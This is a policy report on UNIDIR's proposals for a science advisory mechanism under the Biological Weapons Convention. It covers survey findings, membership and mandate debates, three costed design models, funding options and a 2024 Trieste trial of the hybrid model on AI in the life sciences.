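# UNIDIR's proposals for a science and technology review mechanism under the Biological Weapons Convention

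## Why did UNIDIR study a science mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention, and how?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. By 2021 it had 183 member countries (States Parties), but no standing body of scientists to advise them on how advances in biology affect the ban. That year the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a study of how they could create one. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) compared 20 advisory bodies that serve other treaties and organisations, surveyed governments, and set out three designs with an estimated cost for each. The study used the term "review mechanism", and negotiators have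 since preferred "advisory mechanism". This report uses "science mechanism" for both.

### Why a broad ban still needs scientists

Article I of the Convention defines a biological weapon by its purpose. A country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a shell. The treaty does not list forbidden microbes, so the same rule covers germs that nobody had thought of in 1972.

Governments at the time expected scientists to create new germs. In 1969 the US Department of Defense told a congressional committee that making a new infective microorganism would probably be possible within five to ten years. *Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…* (2021), an essay on the disarmament blog The Trench, takes its title from that briefing. It also recounts that in later talks on inspections, some negotiators feared a list of pathogens for inspectors might be mistaken for the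 full scope of the ban, so they wrote into their draft that the list was not exhaustive.

The convention's definition already covers weapons made with new science, but scientific advances can still change how well the convention works. Revill and colleagues point out that advances in biology could make these weapons look more useful to a government or undermine export controls. Advances could also improve the detection of outbreaks and help countries to cooperate on peaceful research. Because the definition depends on purpose, governments have to judge each new line of work, and a diplomat without training in biology will struggle to do that alone.

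The field has also grown and spread. Between 1990 and 2018, by the study's count, the number of countries publishing academic articles on biotechnology rose from 31 to 113, the number of institutions with authors in the field from 298 to 3,993, and patent grants about fivefold. A handful of well-informed governments could once have kept track of most of this work, but doing so is much harder now.

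Article XII provides for a conference, five years after the Convention's entry into force, to review how the Convention is working, and requires the review to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments". States Parties have continued to hold such conferences, but the article does not assign the scientific work to anyone.

### A treaty without an organisation

The Convention's Review Conference meets about every five years and decides by consensus, so any State Party can block a decision. The Trench's *Staring at disarmament's Rubik Cube* describes how delegates approve the final report paragraph by paragraph on the last day. If one State objects to a paragraph and nobody finds new wording, the others delete the paragraph to save the report. The Eighth Review Conference, in 2016, ended with no review of the Convention and no programme of future work.

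Since 2003 States Parties have also met every year, at Meetings of Experts in the summer and a Meeting of States Parties towards the end of the year. Every State Party can attend the year-end meeting, and some delegations have suggested letting it decide matters of substance. Iran has consistently opposed this. The 2017 meeting agreed on a new programme of work, but only because the failed conference the year before had left it that task.

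The Convention's entire staff is the Implementation Support Unit, which had three people at the time of the study. Each Review Conference has to renew the unit's mandate, posts and budget. At the very end of the 2011 conference, Spain blocked a modest budget increase that would have enlarged the unit.

Diplomats usually compare the Biological Weapons Convention's arrangements with those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has a director-general, an annual conference that can decide by majority vote, and a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. States nominate the experts, and the director-general appoints them, puts questions to them and passes their advice on to governments. The Biological Weapons Convention has no director-general, so nobody has the authority to choose scientific advisers or put questions to them.

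States Parties came closest to creating their own organisation when they negotiated a protocol with inspections, but those talks collapsed in 2001. Even the draft protocol only allowed a future conference to ask for a scientific board. The Trench takes this as proof that negotiators never came close to agreeing on the principle of such a board, and warns against citing the draft as a precedent.

### What the Meetings of Experts did

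Science became a fixed item at the annual meetings after the Seventh Review Conference in 2011. From 2012 to 2015, each five-day Meeting of Experts covered science alongside cooperation, national implementation and one other topic. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015) records two sessions on science that August. Governments and invited guests gave presentations, delegations made statements, and the chair compiled the points into a paper. The meeting noted that this paper "had not been agreed and had no status".

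On 26 April 2016 the British, Polish and US science academies held a roundtable on the problem on behalf of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of such academies. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, the summary of that discussion, lists what participants found wrong:

- States Parties fixed the topics for five years at a time, which made it hard to take up fast-moving advances when they happened.
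- Non-specialists contributed too much, and policy got mixed into what should have been technical discussion.
- Organisers had trouble getting outside scientists to explain what their advances meant for the Convention.
- States Parties that raised specific questions did not get answers.

Individual participants made these complaints, and the roundtable did not adopt them as findings. Some participants thought the meetings had been useful because they brought scientists and diplomats together.

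Participants also complained that science was getting too little attention amid the Convention's other business, and suggested a separate meeting with its own report. States Parties created one, which met for two days a year from 2018. The 2019 session drew 96 delegations and had to cover new developments, risk assessment, a code of conduct for scientists and anything else relevant. On each topic, the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) lists those who spoke and adds that "various views were expressed". The chair wrote a fuller summary, but it again had no status.

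So the separate meeting dealt with only one of several complaints. Revill and colleagues cite the IAP list as evidence that existing arrangements fell short, but they apply it only to "earlier" meetings. They could have applied some of the list to the later meetings too, because in 2017 states again set the broad topics in advance, for the three years to 2020, and the mandate still required a factual report rather than answers to questions.

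### Forty years of proposals

Governments had been asking for a better way to review science and technology since the first Review Conference in 1980, when Argentina proposed a system for their "periodic evaluation". In 1986 the Soviet Union, with Hungary and East Germany, called for a group of scientific experts to study developments relevant to compliance. The European Union called for a Scientific Advisory Panel in 2001, and in 2006 twelve Latin American States proposed meetings of government experts on biotechnology and related fields. None of these proposals led to a standing body.

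The 2016 proposals were more detailed, and they differed on who should get a seat. The Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016) included a draft decision, terms of reference and rules of procedure. It criticized past arrangements for leaving about 4.5 hours a year for science, and proposed a committee of 20 members serving five-year terms. The number was in square brackets to show that it was open to negotiation. States Parties sort themselves into a Western Group, an Eastern European Group and a Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States, and each group would have appointed its share of the committee by internal consensus.

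The United Kingdom and the United States, in papers from the same month, preferred a wider body. The United Kingdom proposed that government experts meet for a week each spring and take their tasks from the annual Meeting of States Parties. The United States proposed that every State Party could nominate technical experts, though probably only one or two each, to keep the body manageable.

In 2019 Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, returned to the idea of a fixed membership. They proposed a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum with 21 members, seven from each regional group, and Chile later joined as a co-sponsor. This was a change for Sweden, which in 2016 had joined Finland and Norway in a paper that favoured open participation.

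Germany presented the forum at the science meeting that summer. Reaching Critical Will's *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from a group that monitors disarmament talks, lists China, India, Japan, Switzerland and the United States among the countries that supported considering such a body. Others replied that there was no consensus and questioned the need for anything new. One State Party then proposed that the meeting recommend a Scientific Advisory Committee, in wording that closely follows the Russian draft of 2016. Some delegations objected to the procedure and others to the wording, and the proposal ended up in the chair's summary, which has no formal status.

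One delegation at the same meeting remarked that a cost estimate would help, and suggested that the Implementation Support Unit might prepare it.

### The study and its sponsors

UNIDIR's study provided such an estimate two years later. UNIDIR is an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva, where the Convention's meetings take place. Two of its programmes worked on the study. James Revill led the Weapons of Mass Destruction and Other Strategic Weapons Programme (the WMD Programme), which covers biological weapons. Giacomo Persi Paoli led the Security and Technology Programme, where Alisha Anand was the research assistant.

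UNIDIR carried out the study as part of a joint project with the German government and the Implementation Support Unit. *Science and Technology Reviews under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a conference abstract by Anand, Revill and colleagues (2021), describes the project as a background review, a survey and a series of workshops in the run-up to the Ninth Review Conference. Two of the abstract's four authors worked for the support unit.

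Both partners had an interest in the outcome. Germany had made its own proposal, and the support unit stood to gain staff because several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, wanted it to have a scientific specialist. The study names its sponsors and identifies the advisory forum as a German proposal, but does not comment on the overlap.

There is little sign that the sponsorship biased the results. UNIDIR compared the German forum with rival proposals and pointed out that it gives each group seven seats regardless of how many countries the group contains. The sponsorship may have had a subtler influence, since a project with these partners was more likely to focus on what kind of mechanism States wanted than on whether they needed one. Most of the survey questions are about design.

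The authors drew on four kinds of evidence:

| Method | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Reviewed 20 science advisory or review bodies outside the Convention, including those of the OPCW, the World Health Organization, NATO and the International Criminal Court |
| Interviews | Held 19 semi-structured interviews with people who had experience of such bodies |
| Past proposals | Read working papers, national statements and other policy material from the Convention's meetings |
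| Survey | Invited all 183 States Parties to fill in an anonymous, voluntary electronic questionnaire |

The comparison is limited because UNIDIR chose bodies that were prominent or that States Parties had already mentioned. The interviewees had backgrounds in science advice, and people who have sat on advisory boards may well think better of them than others do. The comparison and interviews provide good evidence of how such bodies run, but weaker evidence of whether the Convention would benefit from one.

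The study's text dates from 2021, and the interviews it cites are from March and April 2020. It can look newer because UNIDIR uploaded the PDF again in 2023.

### What 42 replies can show

Only 42 States Parties, fewer than a quarter of the total, replied to the survey, despite follow-up emails and telephone calls. Seventeen belonged to the Western Group, seven to the Eastern European Group and 18 to the Non-Aligned group. Thirty-nine rated a science mechanism "essential" or "important", two rated it "somewhat important" and one "not important".

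Revill and colleagues call the results illustrative and say they are not statistically representative of the 183 States. Self-selection is a bigger problem than sample size. A ministry interested in the subject is more likely to complete a long questionnaire than one that has no view, or one that dislikes the idea and sees nothing to gain by saying so. If UNIDIR had drawn 42 States at random and all had replied, 39 in favour would have left little doubt that a large majority supported the idea. The replies were also regionally unbalanced, since the Non-Aligned group is by far the largest of the three but sent only one more reply than the Western Group.

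The survey shows that at least 39 governments, spread across all three groups, thought a science mechanism important at the time. This fits the broad support that the chair had reported from the 2019 meeting. The 93 per cent figure covers only the States Parties that replied, and 141 did not. A favourable answer also did not commit a government to a particular design. A few governments sent in conflicting sets of answers from different departments, and UNIDIR had to ask them for a single set.

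The three unenthusiastic replies matter despite their small number because consensus gives each State Party a veto. Two came from the Non-Aligned group and one from the Western Group. The reasons given were that a mechanism made no sense while the Convention lacked any means of verification, or that it should wait for an institution to implement Article X, the provision on international cooperation in peaceful biology. The Trench suggests, as a guess based on the public record, that the lone "not important" may have been Iran's, since Iran had argued in 2015 that only a body created by a legally binding agreement could monitor science for the Convention. The same essay adds that a State that cares little about a science mechanism can still trade its consent for something it wants.

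## What has to be decided about mandate, membership and reporting?

Governments that want a science mechanism still have to agree on what it should do, who should sit on it and what it should write. In UNIDIR's survey, they differed much more on these points than on whether to have a mechanism. The order of the decisions matters because the tasks that States Parties set will largely determine which experts they need, and the choice of experts affects what kind of report the group can agree on. Not every government answered every survey question, so the totals vary.

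### What the mechanism is for

UNIDIR asked governments what the mechanism's mandate should be and allowed more than one answer. Of 42 respondents, 36 chose analysis of scientific and technical issues, 32 chose recommendations and 31 chose information. If a company started selling a cheaper machine for making DNA, for example, information would cover what the machine can do, and analysis would cover whether it makes a toxin easier to produce. A recommendation might be that governments license its buyers.

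Revill and colleagues found it unclear what governments would do with recommendations. National rules depend on more than science, and an international body is not always well placed to propose them. Scientists may also know too little about the politics of the Convention to give useful policy advice. When UNIDIR asked governments about written outputs, 37 of 38 called recommendations "essential" or "important", but at least five of those 37 had not included recommendations in their answers about the mandate.

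Governments agreed more about which subjects the mechanism should cover. All 41 that answered thought it important or essential to cover the risks of new science. Thirty-eight said the same about compliance with the Convention, 37 about the benefits of new science and 35 about national implementation. Support was weaker for covering help to countries threatened by a biological attack (25 of 41) and international cooperation under Article X (28 of 40).

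The overall figure for Article X combines different regional views. Cooperation was important or essential to 16 of 17 Non-Aligned respondents, but to only 7 of 16 Western ones. These numbers are small, but they fit a long-running dispute. The Trench cites a 2015 paper in which Iran insisted that new science must not become a pretext for trade restrictions. Such a government could see a body that studied only risks as a source of pretexts. At a webinar in November 2020, Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned countries, asked for a committee to monitor cooperation under Article X and did not mention science reviews. Adding cooperation to the mandate might therefore win over some of these countries, or they might still insist on a separate committee.

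A broad mandate is possible, but it requires a broad range of expertise. One respondent suggested spreading out the work by considering risks every year and national implementation only at the Review Conferences, which are held every five years.

### Who chooses the questions

The Convention has no director-general to put questions to the experts. It also has no suitable strategy documents, which is where the scientific board that advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court finds its topics. Revill and colleagues set out five other ways to choose topics, which States Parties could combine:

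| Who chooses | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The annual Meeting of States Parties | States keep control and can change topics each year | They must spot the issue early, word a question that science can answer and agree on a decision |
| The Review Conference | Every State Party has approved the programme | Urgent topics may wait five years, and a failed conference could block any change |
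| An intermediary body | It can add topics between meetings and help to word them | States must first agree to create it |
| The chairs of the annual meetings, with the Implementation Support Unit | They can act quickly and turn governments' concerns into scientific questions | The unit may need a scientist |
| The experts themselves, within a framework set by States | They can respond fastest and know which questions they can answer | Governments may not accept it |

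The more control States Parties keep over the agenda, the longer the mechanism is likely to take to address a new topic. Participants in the 2016 roundtable that IAP summarised showed little support for fixing a full programme at the Review Conference. They wanted the mechanism to be able to comment on advances while they were in the news, and suggested a standing agenda item under which experts could raise new advances. One respondent to UNIDIR's survey wrote that the choice of topics "must not be subject to 'veto'".

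Most governments seemed willing to share the task of setting priorities. Of 37 respondents, 33 said States Parties should have an important or essential part in it, and 33 of 39 said the same of the experts. The figures were 30 of 40 for the chair of the science meeting and 27 of 40 for the chair of the Meeting of States Parties. Existing bodies already take topics from both experts and the policymakers they advise. The European Union's chief scientific advisers can propose topics as well as receive them, and the OPCW board has often suggested subjects that a temporary working group (experts convened for a limited time to study one topic) then took up.

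Someone also has to check that the question is a scientific one. Revill and colleagues quote a 2001 description of the OPCW board as a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that only appeared to be technical. The EU system guards against this by using a scoping paper, written before the work starts, to define the question and check that scientists can reasonably answer it. States Parties could copy this step with little effort, however they choose topics.

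### A fixed group or an open meeting

Governments disagreed most clearly about membership. Of 41 respondents, 23 preferred a limited number of experts, most often between 10 and 30, and 12 preferred some form of open-ended participation. Both the Western and the Non-Aligned respondents were split, so a simple trade between the regional groups cannot settle the matter.

A small group is cheaper and easier to manage. If the same people return each year, they learn how the Convention works and what governments need from them. The EU has only seven chief scientific advisers, a number that one interviewee called "magical" because it is odd and large enough to cover the main sciences. But those seven have the support of 20 staff and a consortium of about 100 science academies. A group of seven serving the Convention would have a support unit of three people. Revill and colleagues also warn that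 any group of fewer than ten will lack geographical and disciplinary range.

The OPCW board started with 20 members and now has 25. One interviewee with experience of a board that size thought it could represent different disciplines and regions while staying manageable. Twenty-five people could not cover all the biology relevant to the Convention, so members would need help from guest speakers, temporary working groups or a list of outside experts. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for a similar combination of recognised experts and freedom to consult others.

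Some governments favour open participation on principle. One respondent argued that no State Party should be excluded from a discussion held under the treaty. An open meeting can also draw on more specialists and spread knowledge to countries that have few specialists themselves. The scientific body of the UN climate convention is open to every member country.

In an open mechanism, States can send anyone they like, which is why one interviewee said that large open meetings "can look like a political endeavour". Attendance also changes from year to year, which makes it harder to develop advice. Experts from poorer countries may not come unless someone pays for their travel. An open mechanism would need some check on who attends, or it could draw the same complaints about non-specialists and policy as the Convention's open Meetings of Experts.

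### Choosing members and keeping them independent

If States Parties limit the membership, someone has to choose the members. In the limited bodies that UNIDIR compared, an official or an office usually does this:

| Body | Members | Who selects them |
|---|---|---|
| EU chief scientific advisers | 7 | The EU's scientific advice unit |
| WHO Malaria Vaccine Advisory Committee | 12 | A WHO director |
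| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 | The director-general, from States' nominations |
| UN Environment Programme Scientific Advisory Panel | 28 | The secretariat |

The Convention has nobody with this authority. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* describes how much such an official helped under the Chemical Weapons Convention. From 1993 to 1997 a preparatory commission failed to agree on terms of reference for the OPCW board, partly because its members disagreed about the director-general's role. After the treaty entered into force and the first director-general took office, member countries settled the terms within seven months. It also helped that the treaty already required a board and that the countries had set themselves a deadline. States Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had no such official, requirement or deadline when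 UNIDIR published its study.

Governments wanted members who were both expert and representative. Of 41 respondents, 39 rated technical expertise as important or essential, and 37 of 40 said the same of geographical representation. These aims can conflict. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) analysed interviews with 35 senior WHO staff. One said that very technical fields have few experts worldwide, so putting geography first may mean losing expertise. Another suggested that committees could find balance if they looked harder. Staff under time pressure tended to invite people they already knew, and some recommended open calls for candidates. An open call might also suit the Convention, since experts could be considered without a government's nomination, but someone would still have to choose among them.

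Terms of office are less contentious. Of 40 respondents, 24 preferred terms of three to five years. OPCW board members serve three years and can serve three more. In 2009 the director-general had to extend five members' terms because the board was about to lose too much expertise at once, a problem that staggered terms avoid. Germany and its co-sponsors proposed that States Parties appoint members for five years at each Review Conference. If a conference failed, as the one in 2016 did, their forum could be left without members.

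Of 40 respondents, 23 wanted members to elect their own leaders, as the OPCW board does every year, and 14 wanted States Parties to appoint them. UNIDIR's interviewees disagreed about whether a chair most needs scientific standing or political weight. Several stressed the chair's role in keeping politics out of technical discussions, and one put the chair's workload at 60 days a year.

Members' independence is harder to secure than a good chair. *Truth, science and chemical weapons* (Smallwood, 2023), a 2009 doctoral thesis that the University of Sussex reposted in 2023, drew on a long placement inside the OPCW. It found that some board members, although appointed by the director-general, had kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations. The thesis also links how States treat experts internationally to their habits at home, which rules of procedure in Geneva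 cannot easily change.

Gopinathan and colleagues conclude that advisers need autonomy from the institution that convenes them, from their employers and from those who receive their advice. Under the Convention, the same governments could fill all three roles. States Parties would set up the mechanism and read its reports, and many of the available experts work in government laboratories or ministries.

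When UNIDIR asked governments about possible safeguards, 31 of 39 respondents supported explicit instructions to keep to technical matters, 26 supported having members declare that they act independently, and 24 supported declarations of competing interests. Just under half wanted someone to evaluate members' technical credentials. The most popular safeguard is the least demanding, since an instruction does little to stop an expert from taking a delegation's advice. Declarations of interests would reveal more if they covered employers as well as financial interests. WHO staff complained that their own rules dealt mainly with financial interests and paid too little attention to institutional ones.

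### Meetings and staff

Twenty of 39 respondents wanted the mechanism to meet twice a year, and 13 wanted it to meet once. Most also thought it needed more staff than the support unit had. Of 40 respondents, 17 wanted an extra full-time post, eight a part-time post and seven a dedicated secretariat, while five thought the existing three staff were enough.

Governments mainly wanted these staff to organise meetings and handle communications, and were less keen on them contributing to the science. WHO's experience suggests that the two roles are hard to separate. Some WHO staff described themselves as neutral administrators, while others thought they should explain the political context to the experts and help make recommendations usable. One admitted that it was hard not to steer a committee towards a preferred answer. A scientist in the support unit would face the same temptation, particularly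 if the post included drafting the questions and the reports.

### Reports and disagreements

The reports would have at least two kinds of reader. Of 41 respondents, 39 rated national technical experts an important or essential audience, and 34 of 39 said the same of diplomats in Geneva. The two groups will rarely want the same document. WHO's handbook advises against writing one guideline for very different audiences. One of UNIDIR's interviewees recalled that authors on another advisory body had not known who they were writing for.

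Each type of output had broad support among the governments surveyed. Support for recommendations was nearly unanimous, and 37 of 40 respondents wanted short briefing papers, 33 of 40 annual reports and 32 of 38 in-depth technical reports. Thirty-six of 40 also supported side events with time for questions. The OPCW already runs "science for diplomats" lectures, often with a practical demonstration. Respondents did not have to rank these products, so the survey gives little idea of which they would drop if time or money ran short.

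Experts will sometimes disagree, and most bodies in UNIDIR's comparison work by consensus. Asked how to handle disagreements, 24 of 40 respondents wanted the report to include minority views, 18 wanted a procedure for narrowing differences and 16 supported voting. One such procedure is the Delphi method, which the UN Secretary-General's former scientific board used. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again.

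If every expert had to approve every sentence, a single member could block a finding, much as a single State can block a decision at the Review Conference. Recording minority views would avoid this, and the Russian and German proposals both allowed reports to show disagreement. A member could still use a dissent to put a government's position on record, so WHO's practice of explaining the reasons for divergent views would also be worth adopting.

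### How one decision changes the others

If States Parties asked for recommendations as well as analysis, some members would need to know what governments can realistically do, which a list of publications does not show. One survey respondent called balanced geographical representation a prerequisite for any "action-orientated" mechanism, which would rule out a very small group. One WHO official thought that scientists should control the reviews of evidence but that policymakers should help to draft the recommendations. Another recalled that a 2011 report on the International Health Regulations, the global rules on disease outbreaks, was technically excellent but failed to attract the political attention it needed. Involving policymakers makes independence harder to protect, however. Staff would also have to keep the assessment of evidence separate from the bargaining over recommendations,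 which a part-time meeting organiser probably could not do.

Holding an open meeting also affects the report. A working group at the IAP roundtable thought that negotiating a consensus text in an open-ended setting would take too much time away from scientific discussion. A report in the chair's name would be quicker but might carry less weight, and the chairs' summaries from the Meetings of Experts had no formal status. States Parties that want both open participation and an agreed report would have to hold longer meetings or give the drafting to a smaller group.

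## What would UNIDIR's three models look like, and what would they cost?

Revill and colleagues end their study with three complete designs: a fixed group of experts, an open meeting, and a combination of the two. Each would add one full-time official to the Implementation Support Unit.

### The limited-participation model

States Parties nominate 20 to 30 technical experts, who can serve up to two three-year terms. The experts elect a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each regional group. The Review Conference sets their topics every five years. Between conferences, the chairs of the Meeting of States Parties and the annual science meeting can consider extra topics, with help from the support unit.

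The group meets in Geneva twice a year, first for a week to discuss the science and later for three days to draft a technical report and any recommendations. Members aim for consensus but include minority views where necessary. The report goes to diplomats in Geneva and to technical experts in national governments.

This is close to how the OPCW board works and to Russia's 2016 proposal. Revill and colleagues do not say who would choose the members if States nominated too many people.

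### The open-ended model

Any interested State Party can send one or two experts, normally at its own expense. The chair of the Meeting of States Parties picks a chair and two vice-chairs from these experts. The Review Conference sets only a broad mandate, and individual States can submit questions at any time. The chair of the Meeting of States Parties, the support unit and the mechanism's leaders decide together which questions are suitable, and they can write a scoping paper to define those questions.

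The experts meet for one week a year and finish their report online afterwards. The report goes to States Parties and their technical experts, and again includes minority views where there is no consensus.

A State with an urgent question would not have to wait for a Review Conference, as it might have to under the limited model. But drafting a report looks harder, because perhaps a hundred people would have to agree on it by correspondence.

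### The hybrid model

The hybrid model starts with an open week, possibly held alongside a scientific conference. Qualified experts nominated by governments attend, along with selected experts from outside government. A rapporteur from the support unit then writes a factual technical report on the discussion and can include some provisional analysis.

That report goes to all States Parties and to a committee of 20 experts. States nominate candidates, and the chair of the Meeting of States Parties selects members for their expertise while balancing disciplines, regions and genders. The committee turns the technical report into short briefings, works out what it means for the Convention and adds recommendations where appropriate. Its chair and two vice-chairs present the results at a dedicated session of the Meeting of States Parties.

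This design does specify who would choose the experts, but the person in that role changes often. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' log *News from 2019* (2019) lists a Macedonian diplomat as chair of the 2018 meeting and a French one as chair in 2019. Revill and colleagues do not specify who would set the hybrid's questions.

They suggest the order could be reversed, with a small closed group discussing a topic before a wider, open meeting does. The group could then give the meeting a well-defined question. But if the meeting also had the final say over the report, governments could reopen the experts' conclusions.

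A 2019 journal article had already proposed a hybrid. It compared standing advisory boards, ad hoc working groups, peer review and wikis, and proposed a combination that would be broad, diverse and transparent. UNIDIR's version deals more directly with the dispute over membership. Revill and colleagues argue that this dispute is smaller than it looks, because a fixed group would bring in outsiders and many States would not send anyone to an open meeting.

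### The budgets

The study gives an annual budget for each model:

| Item | Limited | Open-ended | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel for a one-week meeting | $93,000 (25 experts) | $82,400 (20 sponsored experts) | $77,400 (20 sponsored experts) |
| Travel for a three-day meeting | $73,150 (25 experts) | none | $73,150 (25 experts) |
| Presenting results at the annual meeting | none | none | $4,858 |
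| Meeting rooms | $6,160 | $3,850 | $6,160 |
| Translation | $44,200 | $44,200 | $49,725 |
| Full-time staff post | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| **Total** | **$405,090** | **$319,030** | **$399,873** |
| Staff post as share of total | 47% | 59% | 47% |

The staff post is the largest item in every model. If the limited group drafted its report online instead of meeting a second time, its budget would fall by $75,460 to $329,630, only $10,600 more than the open-ended model, and the post would make up 57 per cent of it. Making the post half-time would save more, about $94,000, but would leave less time for the scientific work assigned to the support unit, especially in the hybrid model, where its rapporteur writes the first report.

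The hybrid budget has two inconsistencies, though neither would change a government's decision. A week in Geneva for 20 experts from poorer countries costs $5,000 less than in the open-ended budget, with no explanation. The three-day meeting is for a committee of 20, but the budget covers travel for 25. Paying for 20 at the same rate would save $14,630.

### What the totals leave out

Revill and colleagues say their figures are illustrative and exclude interpretation, which can be expensive. The BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) estimated $239,200 for interpretation and meeting servicing at the two meetings planned for 2012, or $119,600 each. A small committee could perhaps work in one language, but an open meeting under a UN-serviced treaty probably could not. Adding $119,600 for the open week would raise the cost of the open-ended model to about $439,000 and that of the hybrid to about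 $519,000. The open-ended model would then cost more than a limited group working without interpreters.

The open-ended model's total also leaves out the cost of experts whose own governments pay for them. If each of the 96 delegations at the 2019 science meeting sent one expert, and the mechanism sponsored 20 of them, governments would pay for the other 76. At the limited model's rate of $3,720 per person for a week, that comes to about $283,000, nearly as much as the official budget. The actual cost might be lower, because some of those delegates would be diplomats already living in Geneva. The hybrid model's total leaves out the same kind of cost for its open week.

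The limited model's budget is also incomplete, because it includes no money for the temporary working groups that Revill and colleagues think the model would need.

The travel estimates look high compared with what similar bodies spend. UNIDIR budgets $93,000 to bring 25 people to Geneva for a week. The OPCW's board, which also has 25 members, costs about $45,000 per meeting, and the OPCW provides the venue free. The International Criminal Court's 15-member scientific board costs $24,000 to $36,000 for its annual two-day meeting, excluding staff. The UN Secretary-General's former board cost more, at about $140,000 per meeting, but that included its secretariat. The EU's chief scientific advisers cost $120,000 to $180,000 a year. The meetings differ in length and the figures cover different things, so the comparison is rough.

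UNIDIR's cost figures all date from 2021. In August 2025, the Implementation Support Unit presented newer estimates for science activities to the Working Group, which has been negotiating ways to strengthen the Convention since 2023. CBW Events' *Scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the talks, records the presentation.

### Would many States pay less than $100?

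Revill and colleagues write that the limited and open-ended models would each cost many States less than $100 a year under the usual division of costs. UNODA's *Financial Matters* explains that the Convention receives nothing from the UN's regular budget and that its members share the cost of meetings according to the UN's scale of assessments. The scale sets each country's percentage mainly by national income and is adjusted because the Convention and the UN have different members.

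For a total of $405,090, any State with a rate below 0.0247 per cent would pay less than $100. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) gives the rates for 2025 to 2027. Of the UN's 193 members, 107 have rates below 0.0247 per cent, and 101 of those belong to the Convention. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026) counted 189 States Parties in 2025, so more than half of them would pay less than $100. Uzbekistan, at 0.024 per cent, would pay about $97, and countries on the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would pay about $4.

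The United States would pay 22 per cent, or nearly $90,000, and China more than $80,000. Together they would cover more than two fifths of the bill, and either could block it.

Sending experts to meetings can also cost a small country more than its assessed share. Under the open-ended model, sending one to Geneva without sponsorship would cost more than 35 times as much as a $100 contribution.

These sums are small for governments but large relative to the Convention's budget. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) reports that the support unit estimated that another proposed body, a working group meeting 20 days a year, would cost about $600,000, or roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget. That implies a budget of around $2 million, and UNIDIR's models would add 16 to 20 per cent to it. The Trench points out that proposals on science and on Article X cooperation would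 both need extra resources. Governments that want both would have to agree to a larger increase, and Spain's objection in 2011 showed that even a modest one can fail.

### Who should pay

Of 40 governments that answered UNIDIR's question on funding, 20 preferred a mix of voluntary contributions and assessed ones, which every State Party has to pay. Ten wanted only voluntary contributions. Non-Aligned respondents were more supportive of voluntary funding than other respondents were.

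Governments were much readier to pay for some costs than for others:

| Cost | Respondents willing to cover it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Meetings | 33 |
| Institutional support, such as staff | 27 |
| Producing and translating outputs | 27 |
| Other events | 20 |
| Travel for experts from poorer countries | 17 |
| Travel for all experts | 14 |

Revill and colleagues propose to fund the limited model mainly from assessed contributions. These would cover travel for every member, which makes up 41 per cent of the budget, but only 14 of the 40 governments supported paying for it. If each government paid for its own expert instead, the mechanism would be cheaper, but poorer countries might stop nominating people and members might feel more like delegates.

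The study proposes using assessed contributions to cover the open-ended model's basic meeting costs, and voluntary contributions and a sponsorship programme to bring in experts from poorer countries. The Convention already had a similar programme for its 2019 Meetings of Experts. The hybrid model would also use assessed contributions for basic costs, with voluntary contributions when States wanted answers to additional questions. Under Russia's 2016 proposal, by contrast, States Parties would jointly fund one five-day session a year, and any further meetings would have to take place at no additional cost to them.

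Voluntary funding makes it hard to plan. One of UNIDIR's interviewees, who had worked with the UN Environment Programme's scientific panel, said that the panel's uncertain budget had made it very hard to get people together. The Implementation Support Unit said in August 2025 that assessed funding for core activities would improve advance planning, according to CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025). An official on a short contract paid for by one or two donors would also be in a weak position to run a mechanism meant to be independent.

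Assessed contributions are more predictable, but States do not always pay on time. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* quotes the 2016 Review Conference's reminder that, under UN rules, "funds must be available before meetings can be held". In 2018 States Parties agreed to a cash reserve, the Working Capital Fund, which was established in 2019. A science mechanism funded by assessed contributions would still depend on States paying them.

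### The trial in Trieste

The hybrid is the only one of the three models anyone has tried out for the Convention. The InterAcademy Partnership, the network behind the 2016 roundtable, ran a simulation of it with the US National Academies. The Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) describes the procedure.

The organisers chose the topic, artificial intelligence (AI) in the life sciences, and kept it broad so that an open meeting could narrow it. That meeting took place online on 14 November 2023, with the same agenda in the morning and afternoon to suit different time zones. A smaller group then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. Both meetings were by invitation only. The organisers chose participants first for their scientific credentials and then to balance regions, genders and career stages. Name tags did not identify participants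 as representatives of their countries.

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, the record of the Trieste discussion, lists 20 online observers and 38 invited participants from 32 countries. The participants considered how AI could help or harm security, biotechnology and international cooperation in the context of the Convention. They identified AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant, because the same tools could help design medicines or toxins, and suggested that a temporary working group study it. A science adviser drafted the report overnight, and participants revised it at the meeting. The organisers thought a real board would need about a month for this.

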